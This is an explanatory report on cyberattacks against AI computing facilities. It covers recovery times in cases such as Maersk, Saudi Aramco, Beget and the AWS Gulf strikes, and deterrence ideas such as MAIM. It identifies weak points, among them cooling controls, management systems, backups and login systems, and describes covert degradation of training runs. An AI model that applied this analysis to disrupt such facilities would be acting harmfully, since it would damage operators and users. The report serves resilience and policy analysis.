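# Cyberattacks on AI computing facilities: how long disruption lasts and whether attacks can be deterred

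## What would be attacked, and what does deterring an attack mean?

An AI compute facility is a data center used mainly to train or run large AI models. The most capable models depend on a small number of very large facilities at fixed locations that anyone can find on a satellite image. These facilities' value to governments and armies makes them targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf, the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers able to run AI, according to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Strategists call attacks by physical force kinetic. A cyberattack reaches the same facilities through software and networks, and it tends to leave less evidence of who acted, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out.

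How much such an attack matters depends largely on recovery time, the time from the start of a disruption until a stated level of service is restored. If a rival can disable a facility only for an afternoon, the owner has little need to deter the attack or to fear a threat of one. If the outage would last several months, both governments would have reason to think about retaliation beforehand.

### The parts of a facility

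The arithmetic happens on accelerators, chips that perform the same operation on many numbers at once. Many are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia; Amazon and Google design their own. Operators pack them tightly so that they can exchange data quickly. Nvidia's NVL72 rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. (Epoch AI is a research group that estimates the size of these sites, largely from satellite images and permits.)

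Cables and switches join the racks into a network, so that many thousands of chips can work on one model. Storage systems hold the training data, the finished models and the checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training so that the run can restart from them. Scheduling software, also called orchestration software, assigns jobs to chips and moves work away from chips that fail. The chips cost far more than this software but sit idle without it. Staff control all of this from separate management computers. An essay in Small Wars Journal adds firmware, the low-level software inside each device, and stresses that all these layers have to run in sync.

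All the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) estimates that air can remove roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack before the required airflow becomes impractical. Denser facilities therefore pump liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to a loop of water, and chillers or cooling towers release that heat outdoors. Power comes from the grid, on-site generating plants, or both, with batteries and diesel generators as backup. In the United States, diesel covers only short emergencies. Epoch AI notes that a gigawatt-scale set of generators could reach the pollution threshold for a major permit within a few hours.

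Industrial control systems, also called operational technology, run a data center's pumps, breakers, fire suppression and door locks. Anthony Ferrante, a former White House cyber official, says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* that an attacker who compromised them "could essentially shut down all those computers". Grant Geyer makes a similar case in CyberScoop's *Why data centers now belong on the critical infrastructure list*, adding that building controls stay in service for many years with uneven safeguards. Geyer works for a security vendor and has an interest in the conclusion, but data centers' dependence on these controls is an engineering fact. Data centers also depend on outside utilities. American Security Project points out that many large data center clusters draw water from small municipal utilities with few IT staff.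 In November 2023 Iranian hackers forced one such utility, in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, to run its system by hand.

The largest site by power is the Anthropic-Amazon facility at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its IT power, the power for computing equipment alone, at about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. With Epoch's usual allowance for cooling and losses at Amazon sites, New Carlisle would draw roughly 1,240 megawatts at peak. According to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), its 18 buildings hold Amazon's Trainium2 chips, with computing capacity equal to about 818,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, at an estimated cost of $39.3 billion.

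SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power (946 megawatts) than New Carlisle but more computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates 1.112 million H100-equivalents and a cost of $35.8 billion. Epoch expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so New Carlisle may not actually have more power. These figures will also date quickly. Epoch calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

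The two sites differ in equipment as well as size. New Carlisle cools its chips with air and has no large outdoor cooling plant. Colossus 2 relies on rows of chillers and dry coolers, a battery plant, and gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Recovery at one site would therefore be a poor guide to recovery at the other.

### Training and serving

Training builds a model, and serving, also called inference, runs the finished model to answer users' requests. One site often does both. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) represents a typical gigawatt facility as a training cluster and an inference cluster that share a cooling system. In that arrangement, a cooling failure would stop both clusters.

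A large training run is a single job that uses many chips for a long time. Epoch AI, writing before any site had reached a gigawatt, expected developers to keep such runs at one location for about two more years, partly because links between sites add points of failure. If an attack halts a run, customers don't notice, but the developer loses the hours of the outage and any computation since the last checkpoint.

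Users notice within seconds when a facility stops serving a model, but serving is easier to move to another site. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel from Texas to Tokyo, while a model takes around ten seconds to write a long answer, so a distant site can take over without much loss of quality. That site needs a copy of the model and spare chips. The chips are harder to get because demand for AI computing exceeds supply, as the American Security Project observes, and few operators can afford to leave chips idle in case of an attack.

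Developers also share buildings. Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself all use Colossus 2, so an attack meant to stop one company's training run there could easily cut off another company's customers. Anthropic also uses New Carlisle and could move work there, but the two sites run different chips, so engineers would usually have to adapt a job first.

### Four effects of a cyberattack

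The mildest effect is interruption of service, where the facility stops or slows but its equipment and data stay intact. Staff recover by removing the cause, checking that the attacker has gone, and restarting. The checking can take longer than the restart, because staff who bring systems back too early may lose them again.

An attack can erase data while leaving the machines in working order. In March 2026, attackers wiped thousands of servers and other devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment, and reportedly halted its production worldwide, according to CyberScoop. How fast a victim recovers from a wipe depends on its backups, and on whether the attacker could reach those too. For an AI developer, the worst loss would be the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because without a copy it would have to repeat the training. Weights take up only terabytes, according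 to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the policy institute IAPS, so a spare copy elsewhere is cheap to store. But each copy gives a thief another chance to steal the weights, so protecting against sabotage can increase a developer's exposure to espionage.

Silent corruption puts errors into data, software or a model without any visible outage. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, ranks this as worse than being offline, because the system seems to perform well while malicious code spreads. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes a system of deterrence by sabotage called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), describes hackers who quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model disappoints. Training runs vary unpredictably even without bugs, which helps to hide such attacks. In a critique,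 *Refining MAIM* (2025), MIRI doubts that this would hide them well, because developers track a model's performance closely throughout training and can go back to the last good checkpoint. That seems right for damage large enough to show up in the measurements. Tracking and checkpoints help less against a flaw that the measurements miss, because the developer would have no reason to go back and no sure way to tell which checkpoint was clean. Recovery starts only when somebody notices the corruption, and the work done in the meantime may be worthless.

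Physical damage from a cyberattack is rarer and can last longest. Stuxnet, a piece of malware, broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, though MIRI estimates that it affected about 11 percent of the machines it could have. In an AI compute facility, the obvious danger is overheating. American Security Project warns that a cooling failure can force a shutdown and, in the worst case, destroy hardware. Backups can't restore a burnt-out chip or transformer, so the operator has to find, buy, ship and install a replacement, and recovery time depends on manufacturing and shipping. A facility with duplicate power, cooling and chips would avoid this wait but cost roughly twice as much.

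A single operation can have several of these effects, and outsiders often cannot tell which. In 2024, hackers linked to Ukraine's security service claimed to have "virtually destroyed" (American Security Project's wording) a data center that served the Russian military. The phrase doesn't make clear whether the attack broke equipment or only erased data, and recovery times would be very different in the two cases.

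### Denial, punishment and the second strike

Deterring a state means discouraging it from an action it might otherwise take, while compelling it means making it do something it would rather not do. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a study from the research organization RAND, makes this distinction and describes two ways of deterring. Deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to achieve its aim. Deterrence by punishment threatens penalties that outweigh the gains, even if the attack succeeds, and those penalties can fall on something unrelated to the original target.

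For an AI compute facility, denial means strong defenses and quick recovery, which give an attacker little reason to use a valuable cyberweapon on a site that will be running again the next day. Punishment means retaliation, which requires attribution: establishing who carried out the attack with enough confidence to act on it. Denial works without attribution because a resilient facility is hard to disrupt no matter who attacks it.

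*What Deters and Why* explains that many classic theorists also thought denial was more convincing than punishment. An adversary can see defenses, but it has to guess whether a government will punish an attack, and carrying out a punishment risks a wider conflict. This argument was developed for armies and applies less well to AI computing facilities. Resilience deters an adversary only if the adversary knows about it, and a foreign government cannot count the backups and spare chips inside a private company as easily as a general can count tanks near a border.

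A threat depends on capability and will. MIRI defines capability as the technical means to carry out the threat, and will as the resolve to do so despite the consequences for oneself. The threat is credible only if the other side believes in both. A government may have a working cyberweapon and still hesitate to use it, because the adversary could respond in kind. Will is especially doubtful when the victim is a private company on foreign soil. RAND's study calls protecting third parties extended deterrence and finds it typically harder than deterring attacks on one's own country. American-owned data centers in the Gulf are one such case, and American Security Project notes that no legal framework defines what Washington owes them.

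The capability to retaliate must also survive the attack, a condition that nuclear strategists worked out in the 1950s. *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958) put it this way: "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." The paper showed why a few hydrogen bombs on each side would not keep the peace automatically, contrary to what many commentators of the time assumed. In one example, taken from a journalist, one side has ten thousand missiles and the other has ten bombers with ten hydrogen bombs. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate points in the strongest shelters, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack.

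Retaliation by a state that has already been attacked is a second strike, and it is secure if the first attack cannot prevent it. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for the retaliating force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defenses, and destroy its target despite shelters or evacuation. A force that fails at any one of these cannot carry out the threat. The decision is easy to overlook, but RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* stresses that the system of control must itself survive the attack it is meant to deter. When both sides have a secure second strike, neither gains by attacking first or has to hurry in a crisis. A force that can be destroyed on the ground tempts the enemy to attack and its owner to use it early. For a cyber force, the counterpart of a surviving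 bomber is access to the adversary's networks that still works after the first attack.

### Two relationships under one name

Writers on AI and deterrence use this vocabulary for two relationships that have little in common beyond the targets.

In one relationship, a state protects its own facilities. It makes them resilient, which is denial, and threatens to retaliate against attackers, which is punishment. The adversary can comply by doing nothing. The US Congress had this relationship in mind when it required the Pentagon to study, by December 2026, how to deter cyberattacks on defense data systems and the infrastructure that supports them.

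In the other, a state threatens a rival's facilities to restrain the rival's AI project. The best-known version is MAIM, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe as a situation where any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The measures they list escalate from espionage to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centers. They believe the major powers are already in this situation, which they compare to the nuclear standoff of mutual assured destruction.

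That comparison holds only in part. Under MAIM, a state attacks first, in response to something its rival is building, rather than retaliating after an attack as in the nuclear standoff. Any retaliation comes from the victim of the sabotage. In RAND's terms, demanding that a rival halt a project already under way is also closer to compelling than to deterring. The sabotage works by denial, since it aims to make the project fail. If it only delays the project, the threatening state has to resort to punishment, such as attacking targets unrelated to AI.

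Quick recovery helps a state that wants to protect its own data centers, but it weakens a state that hopes to hold back a rival's project by sabotage. Hardening, which makes a facility more difficult to disrupt or quicker to restore, has the same two effects. An operator who wants continuity will pay for it, while Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their large data centers, so that the threat of sabotage remains effective.

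The same two governments can be in both relationships at once, and one can be more exposed than the other. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If an attack closed both sites for a week, the American users would lose about fourteen times as much computing as the users of Huawei's site.

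## How long do computing facilities stay down after a cyberattack?

As of early December 2026, no cyberattack is publicly known to have shut down a frontier AI facility for a long period, so estimates of recovery time have to rely on attacks against other computers. The best-documented victims include two academic supercomputers, two web hosts, an oil company and a shipping line. None is a close match for an AI compute facility, but their staff had to remove the attacker, regain control of the machines, recover data and decide when to reopen, as an AI operator would.

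The answer also depends on what counts as recovery. In the table, "first service" means that some users could work again. "Most service" means that more than half of the service, or its main functions, had returned. "Full service" means that everything had returned. For comparison, the last row shows three outages at one of the supercomputers that were caused by power failures, not attacks.

| Case | What happened | First service | Most service | Full service |
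|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, August 2012 | Malware erased data on at least 30,000 office computers | No public figure | Within 2 weeks | About 5 months |
| Maersk, June 2017 | Malware disabled most Windows computers worldwide | 3 days | 6 to 10 days | About 3 months |
| ARCHER supercomputer, Edinburgh, May 2020 | Operator shut it down after a break-in | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| Balena supercomputer, Bath, May 2020 | Operator shut it down after a break-in | 9 days | 9 days | 9 days |
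| CloudNordic, August 2023 | Attackers encrypted servers and backups | Within 6 days, for some servers without their data | No public figure | Never: most customers lost their data |
| Beget, November 2026 | Attackers erased cloud data | Same day | 4 to 13 days, depending on the measure | At least 25 days; some data lost for good |
| ARCHER, June 2020 | Three power failures, no attacker | 6, 33 and 48 hours | Same | Same |

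### Why one attack has several recovery times

The length of an outage can depend on what counts as recovery, as the case of the Danish shipping line Maersk shows. On June 27, 2017, malware called NotPetya crippled its network within seven minutes, according to ZEUS News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Customers could book online again on June 30. All port terminals were working by July 2, and the company reopened its key applications on July 3 (Smith, 2017, *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*). Maersk's chairman later said that staff had reinstalled more than 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, work that would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive. But Adam Banks, Maersk's former security chief, told a conference in 2025 that the business needed three months to come fully back online (Infosecurity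 Magazine, 2025, *#Infosec2025*).

These figures can all be true because they describe different stages. Most of the commercial harm came early. Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) describes lower business volumes for "a couple of weeks in July" and gives an expected cost of $200 million to $300 million. Banks's figure is $700 million, which includes the recovery itself but not lost revenue. The chairman said volume fell by only 20 percent while the company was working almost without IT. Ships kept sailing, and people could do much of the work by hand. An AI computing facility has no such fallback, because computing is all it produces.

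Accounts of Saudi Aramco's recovery time vary similarly, but the longer figure is less certain because it rests on one person's recollection. CCDCOE's *Shamoon (2012)*, an entry in a legal reference work on cyber operations, reports that malware erased data on three-quarters of the oil company's corporate PCs on August 15, 2012. Two weeks later, The Register (2012) carried a company statement that Aramco had restored its main internal network services and cleaned about 30,000 workstations. In CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), Chris Kubecka, a consultant whom Aramco hired after the attack, said that it hit 35,000 machines and that Aramco needed five months to bring its system back online with a newly secured network. Aramco did not respond to CNNMoney's request to confirm her account. The two accounts could both be true if Aramco restored the basic network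 first and then spent months replacing the systems behind it.

Aramco's oil output held steady throughout at 9.5 million barrels a day, because drilling and pumping ran on separate networks. An attack that reached only an AI developer's offices might likewise leave its data centers running. The longest outages in the table are therefore a limited guide to AI computing. Aramco and Maersk spent months repairing office systems, and neither was trying to restart a large cluster.

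### Shutdowns that the defenders chose

Supercomputers are the facilities most similar to AI training clusters. Both connect many processors through a fast network and run jobs that can last for days. In May 2020, intruders broke into a number of supercomputers across Europe. ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, was offline from May 11 to May 21. Its operators reported that they took it down themselves so they could find and remove every trace of the break-in before bringing it back online (Simpson, Whiting and colleagues, 2020, *ARCHER and ARCHER2 SP Quarterly Report*).

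They replaced the administrators' credentials and made every user set a new password and access key. They restored local file systems to their state before the break-in, scanned the other file systems for altered files, and added defenses and monitoring. Some users could not resume work as soon as the machine reopened. The help desk handled 330 queries in April and 2,686 in May, mostly because of the new passwords and keys.

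James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, gives an almost hour-by-hour timeline in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (2026). Staff took the university's machine, Balena, offline on the afternoon of May 13. By May 19 they still did not know how the intruders had gained control, so they could not be confident that they had closed the opening. They had also been trying to move the machine to a newer version of its operating system, and had run into trouble with another supplier's file system. The company that had assembled Balena had gone out of business.

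On May 20 the team decided not to wait any longer. Nobody could promise that the newer version would keep the intruders out, so the team updated the old version and reopened the machine two days later. It had spent most of the nine days investigating and working on a rebuild that it then abandoned. The method of attack is still not publicly known, according to Davenport, so Balena might never have reopened if Bath had insisted on a full explanation first.

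ARCHER had about 120,000 processor cores and cost £43 million, while Balena had 3,000 cores and cost £1.2 million, yet their outages differed by about a day. Size matters most when staff have to repair machines one at a time. Here the operators were mainly waiting for information and advice, some of it from the same national cyber agency, and that wait is as long for a small site as for a large one. Two machines caught in one campaign can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an estimate of downtime at a gigawatt AI site should not simply scale up with the number of chips.

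ARCHER also allows a rare comparison between outages with and without an attacker. In June 2020 its circuit breakers tripped wrongly three times, cutting the power for about 6, 33 and 48 hours. The break-in damaged no equipment, but it kept the machine down about five times as long as the longest of these failures. After a power failure, staff don't have to wonder whether an intruder is still in the system, but they can still restart too early. ARCHER came back at 8:15 p.m. on June 22 and lost power again at 10:00 the next morning, before its operators knew why the breakers were tripping.

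How long to keep checking is partly a business decision. Balena had 400 users and no paying customers, so a week of caution did the university little harm. But although standard practice would have been to force new passwords on all 25,000 people at the university, Davenport declined to do so days before students began sitting exams online. An AI company that loses revenue and research time every hour would feel more pressure to restart before finding the cause. Restarting that early would shorten the outage but raise the risk of another one.

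Saudi Aramco's experience shows why operators hesitate, since a working network is weak evidence that an attacker has gone. On August 29, 2012, the day The Register reported that Aramco's services had been restored, the attackers posted usernames and passwords for Aramco accounts to prove that they still had access. According to CCDCOE, the chief executive's account was among them.

### Backups, and the systems that control them

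Beget, one of Russia's largest web hosts, is the clearest case so far of an attacker destroying a cloud provider's data in a single night. On the night of November 1–2, 2026, attackers reached the systems Beget used to manage its infrastructure and ran scripts that erased data. *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the losses included customers' virtual servers, which are rented shares of a physical machine, and the company's cloud storage. No group has claimed responsibility, and Beget has not disclosed how the attackers got in.

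The order of recovery depended largely on what the attackers could reach. Physical servers that customers managed themselves were running again on November 2, probably because Beget's central systems had little control over what was on them. Shared hosting, where many websites sit on one server, came back more slowly. More than 60 percent of it was running four days later, according to Clubic's *Un hébergeur russe doit reconstruire son cloud de zéro après une attaque*. Beget lost its entire cloud and had to build a new one. On November 17 customers could again create virtual servers in St. Petersburg, according to ПРАЙМ's *Beget завершает работы по восстановлению виртуального хостинга* (2026).

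On November 15, 13 days after the attack, Beget announced that 215,000 websites and 94 percent of its dedicated servers were working, according to CNews' *Обнуленный хакерами российский хостинг-провайдер подвергся мощнейшей DDoS-атаке* (2026). That was roughly 65 percent of the more than 330,000 active sites it had hosted in October, according to 24.kg's *В РФ инфраструктура хостинг-провайдера Beget полностью уничтожена атаками* (2026). But Москва 24's *Beget снова запустил возможность регистрации доменов* gives only 50,000 sites for November 11, which is hard to reconcile with 60 percent of hosting on November 6. Perhaps one figure counts servers and the other counts websites. Beget probably passed the halfway mark between day 4 and day 13. It resumed registering internet domains on November 27, 25 days after the attack.

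The attackers destroyed Beget's most useful backups, which were all of its full-image backups. A full-image backup is a copy of an entire virtual server that an operator can load and start. Copies of individual files survived for only about half of the customers with virtual servers, and even those customers needed a new server before they could use their files. Beget also lost some of the records that linked accounts to services, 24.kg reports, so staff had to work out again which services each customer had been renting.

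CloudNordic, a Danish host, fared worse. In August 2023 it was moving servers to another data center and connected some infected machines to a network with access to its administrative systems, all its storage and all its backup systems. The attackers encrypted everything, including the primary and secondary backups, so having a second set gave no added protection against this attack. CloudNordic refused to pay a ransom. Xakep's *Датские хостинг-провайдеры потеряли все данные клиентов из-за атаки шифровальщика* (2023) reports that six days later the company had restored only some servers, without their data, and was advising customers to rebuild their sites from their own copies or from a public web archive.

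Keeping backups physically separate seems to matter more than the number of copies. When a military strike damaged a data center in Kyiv in September 2026, a host that kept backups on physically separate systems had all its current virtual servers running at other sites in five days, according to ITLDC's *UA2.IEV* (2026). Beget took longer and restored less, even though its buildings were intact.

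An AI developer that kept copies of its weights and checkpoints at another site would avoid the worst loss. But a facility also needs working configurations for its network, storage and scheduling software, and a record of which jobs belong to which customer. If these were lost, the developer would still have its model, but staff could not use the facility's chips until they had restored the configurations and records.

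Losing the system that controls who can log in can hold up the rest of a recovery. Maersk stored its accounts and permissions in Active Directory, a Microsoft product that manages access to a company's systems. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, each held a copy and kept the others up to date. This protected Maersk if one server or even one office failed, but Bekker (2018) recounts that nobody had planned for all of them being wiped at once. Without a surviving copy, staff could not get the access they needed to repair other systems.

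Maersk was lucky that a power cut had disconnected one domain controller in West Africa before the malware arrived. Bekker places the machine in Ghana, while Banks says it was in Lagos, Nigeria. Maersk flew the drive out by corporate jet but still needed nine days to restore Active Directory. A speaker quoted by ZEUS News called that "not good enough" and said the target should be 24 hours. Banks estimates that the surviving copy saved as much as four weeks. Without it, restoring logins alone might have taken more than five weeks, which would put Maersk among the slow cases in the table.

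Banks describes a similar but smaller problem at Maersk. NotPetya did not infect the company's storage network, so the backups there were sound, but the index that listed them was on an infected server. The consultancy BCG argues that if staff cannot log in, start new machines or redirect traffic during an emergency, they have a "recovery outage" on top of the original one. It recommends precautions such as printed instructions and emergency credentials that work without the central system. AI facilities are exposed to the same problem because they use central scheduling software.

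### The labor of rebuilding

Once staff have clean data and can log in, they still have to rebuild and check the machines. Beget had more than 1,000 servers to inspect by hand, and it removed malicious files and tested data before returning each one to use. On November 15, during this work, unknown attackers flooded its network with traffic that peaked at 2.1 terabits per second. Beget said the flood seemed intended to disrupt its recovery, but that repairs continued as planned. Estimates of recovery time should allow for further attacks during repairs.

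Maersk needed an exceptional number of people to recover, with 2,000 on Banks's internal team and 10,000 more from Deloitte and IBM. It taught sales and support staff to set up PCs so that the engineers could do the harder work. It wanted to send the new software to its offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough, so it sent the files over its partners' networks and had the sticks made locally. Microsoft had found a way to decrypt the infected computers, but only one at a time. Banks chose to rebuild them instead and thinks this saved eight to ten days.

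Aramco overcame a shortage of hard drives by sending representatives to factories in Southeast Asia, where they bought 50,000 drives off the production line, paying extra to go ahead of other customers. This worked because the drives were standard parts and Aramco was very rich. Maersk could borrow cloud engineers from companies that NotPetya had not affected. If a state attacked several AI developers at once, the developers would be competing for the same specialists.

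An AI facility with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would have 12,500 servers. Reinstalling them manually at Maersk's pace of about 400 a day would take roughly a month. Security checks could take longer. Deloitte's *UK Impact Report* describes a team that checked more than 1,200 rebuilt Maersk servers in ten days. At about 120 a day, checking all 12,500 would take more than three months.

No competent operator would reinstall servers by hand if it could avoid it. Servers in an AI cluster are nearly identical, so software can reinstall thousands of them at once from one clean copy, whereas Maersk also had to restore some 2,500 different applications. But automatic reinstallation depends on the management systems, which the attackers seized at Beget, and it may not remove malicious code from the servers' firmware. A facility might reinstall its servers in days if it can trust its management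 systems, but otherwise the time could be much closer to the manual figures.

Practice probably helps, but its effect can't be measured from these cases. Bath had no plan for a security incident on its supercomputer, and the machine's manager was on leave. Spam filters caught the incident emails. ARCHER's staff had heard about the attack from a German computing center, through two national branches of the manufacturer. Davenport nonetheless thinks his improvised team worked very well, and it reopened Balena about as quickly as the professional staff at ARCHER reopened their machine.

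Confusion does more harm at a large company. Maersk's internet phones failed along with its computers, and Banks had an assistant write phone numbers on paper. According to Bloomberg Government, commercial data centers have had little practice moving work to another site after losing one. BCG recommends drills in which staff have to recover without their usual management tools. For an AI developer, a useful drill would have to include restarting a large job on rebuilt machines, which is expensive because it takes thousands of scarce chips out of service.

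Some services never return because their owners decide to close them. In November 2026 an intruder used stolen credentials to enter Rackspace Spot, a cheap cloud service that sold computing capacity by auction. Rackspace revoked the credentials and removed what the intruder had created. A few days later it announced that it would close the service and gave customers until December 8 to leave, according to TechRadar's *Rackspace forced to shut down Spot cloud platform following security breach* (2026). The company cited only "a review of the situation", so the break-in may have been one reason among several. An owner is very unlikely to close a frontier AI site that cost more than $30 billion in the same way.

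### How far these cases apply to AI facilities

If an attack damages only software and the operator keeps clean backups, the cases suggest that most service will return in one or two weeks. A lucky or well-prepared operator might need only a few days. Recovery could take a month or more if the login or management systems are lost, and some recovery work can continue for several months. These ranges come from only six attacks, two of them part of the same campaign, so they are a starting point for planning rather than a forecast.

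Partial recovery might also help a training run less than it helps a web host. When 60 percent of a host's servers return, the websites on them work normally, but a developer with 60 percent of its chips has to restart a large training run at a slower pace or wait. Serving a finished model is more like web hosting, because each group of repaired machines can start answering requests. A facility could therefore restore "most service" to its customers well before its researchers regain the cluster they need.

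The sample is biased toward bad outcomes, because reporters write about hosts that lose their customers' data and rarely about clusters whose staff removed an intruder quickly. The typical attack on a computing facility surely causes a shorter disruption than the typical attack in the table. This bias matters less for deterrence, because a government wants to know what a determined attacker could do.

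A state that wanted to keep an AI facility down might cause longer disruption than the attackers in these cases did. CloudNordic's attackers wanted a ransom. The group that claimed the Aramco attack called it a warning to tyrants. Press reports said that the supercomputer intruders wanted to mine cryptocurrency, though Davenport suspects that this was camouflage. Maersk was one of about 7,000 companies that NotPetya hit because they did business in Ukraine, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Beget is the only case in which the attackers seem likely to have wanted prolonged disruption of a single victim, and nobody knows who they were. A state that had studied one AI facility for years could target its particular weak points. It might also have stronger tools that it has held back because using them would show defenders what to fix.

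None of the attacks in the table broke heavy equipment either. The best-known cyberattacks that reached industrial machinery, Stuxnet and the attacks on Ukraine's grid, hit other kinds of sites. A recent case is more similar to an attack on an AI facility's cooling. In October 2026, cyberattacks reportedly disrupted the refrigeration controls of around 700 French supermarkets, spoiling food and causing equipment problems (Business Standard, *Cyberattacks, tech outages in 2026*, 2026). If a similar attack hit an AI facility, the operator could not safely restart until it trusted the cooling controls, even if every server were clean.

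There is little public evidence about AI sites. The first eight entries in Business Standard's list of major attacks and breaches include a medical manufacturer, a supermarket group, a bank and a cryptocurrency exchange, but no AI compute facility. In August 2026, criminals claimed to have stolen files from CyrusOne, which runs about 50 data centers in the United States and counts Microsoft and Meta among its customers. The files supposedly included floor plans, electrical diagrams and documents on how the company keeps power and cooling running, according to TechRadar's *ShinyHunters hackers claim to have hit data center provider*, which describes no outage. If the claim is true, the files would help someone else cause one, and they would be harder to make obsolete than a stolen password because a building's layout is hard to change.

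A shutdown could also have happened without the public learning of it. Bloomberg Government notes that data center operators may have to report some security incidents under state breach laws or federal rules. But state breach laws exist mainly to protect people whose data an intruder has exposed. If an attack halted a training run for a week without exposing anyone's data, customers might not notice, and the developer would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet.

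## How long does recovery take when equipment is destroyed?

When an attack destroys equipment, backups alone cannot restore a facility. The best evidence on how long replacement takes comes from drone strikes and fires, which have done far more physical damage to data centers than any publicly known cyberattack. Recovery times from these events are best treated as an upper range for a cyberattack.

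### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

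AWS divides each region into availability zones, which have one or more data centers each and can take over from one another. The drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes amidst war*. About 60 AWS services went down in the area, 404 Media reported.

The number of computers lost may have been small. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*, summarizing an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider, reports that 14 racks of rental servers were out of service in the worst-hit Dubai building and that the strike had affected five more. It also reports that water had entered the building and the cooling had failed. The rack count is second-hand and may date from the first days. If it is roughly right, problems with the building, power and cooling probably delayed recovery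 more than the loss of servers did.

AWS repeatedly lengthened its estimate of how long recovery would take. It first expected to need several hours, then at least a day, according to 404 Media. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that by March 3 AWS was warning customers that recovery would be "prolonged". On April 30 it expected to need several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026).

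On September 15, 198 days after the strikes, AWS announced that it had permanently lost resources and data held only in one UAE zone or only in the Bahrain region, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. The loss in Bahrain covered every zone in the region, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the UAE and Bahrain losses together as two facilities. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones, one of which had kept running normally in March. It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

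Bahrain fared worse because it suffered more than one attack. After the first zone failed in March, AWS advised customers to move their work elsewhere, and most did. A second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline. AWS said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". According to Centrum.cz, the zones of a region typically lie within about 100 kilometers of each other. That distance protects one zone from a fire in another, but a military campaign can easily reach them all.

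Some customers recovered much faster than the buildings. Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced the next day that it was fully back, according to Centrum.cz. Others restored backups elsewhere over the following weeks. Customers who kept the only copy of their data in a lost zone never got it back. An AI developer could similarly resume serving a model from another site if there were spare chips, but it would lose the damaged site's capacity until somebody rebuilt it.

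The war explains part of the delay. New strikes interrupted the repairs, and cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz has delayed some data center construction in the Gulf. The closure presumably also slowed the delivery of heavy parts for repairs. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and in October Iranian officials were again threatening companies they link to the American and Israeli war effort.

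An owner in that position has reasons to wait before installing expensive new equipment. The length of the Gulf outage therefore reflects physical damage, continuing danger and a business decision, and nobody outside AWS can tell how much each contributed. A site in Indiana that lost the same equipment to a single covert attack would probably recover faster, because repair crews could work undisturbed and the owner would badly want the site back.

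### Two fires in peacetime

Severe fires show how long recovery takes when nobody interferes with the repairs. Most data center fires are minor. An older tally in Data Center Dynamics put the average downtime at 17.5 hours, but it included false alarms that set off the sprinklers or gas suppression. The fires at Strasbourg in 2021 and Daejeon in 2025 were among the worst on record.

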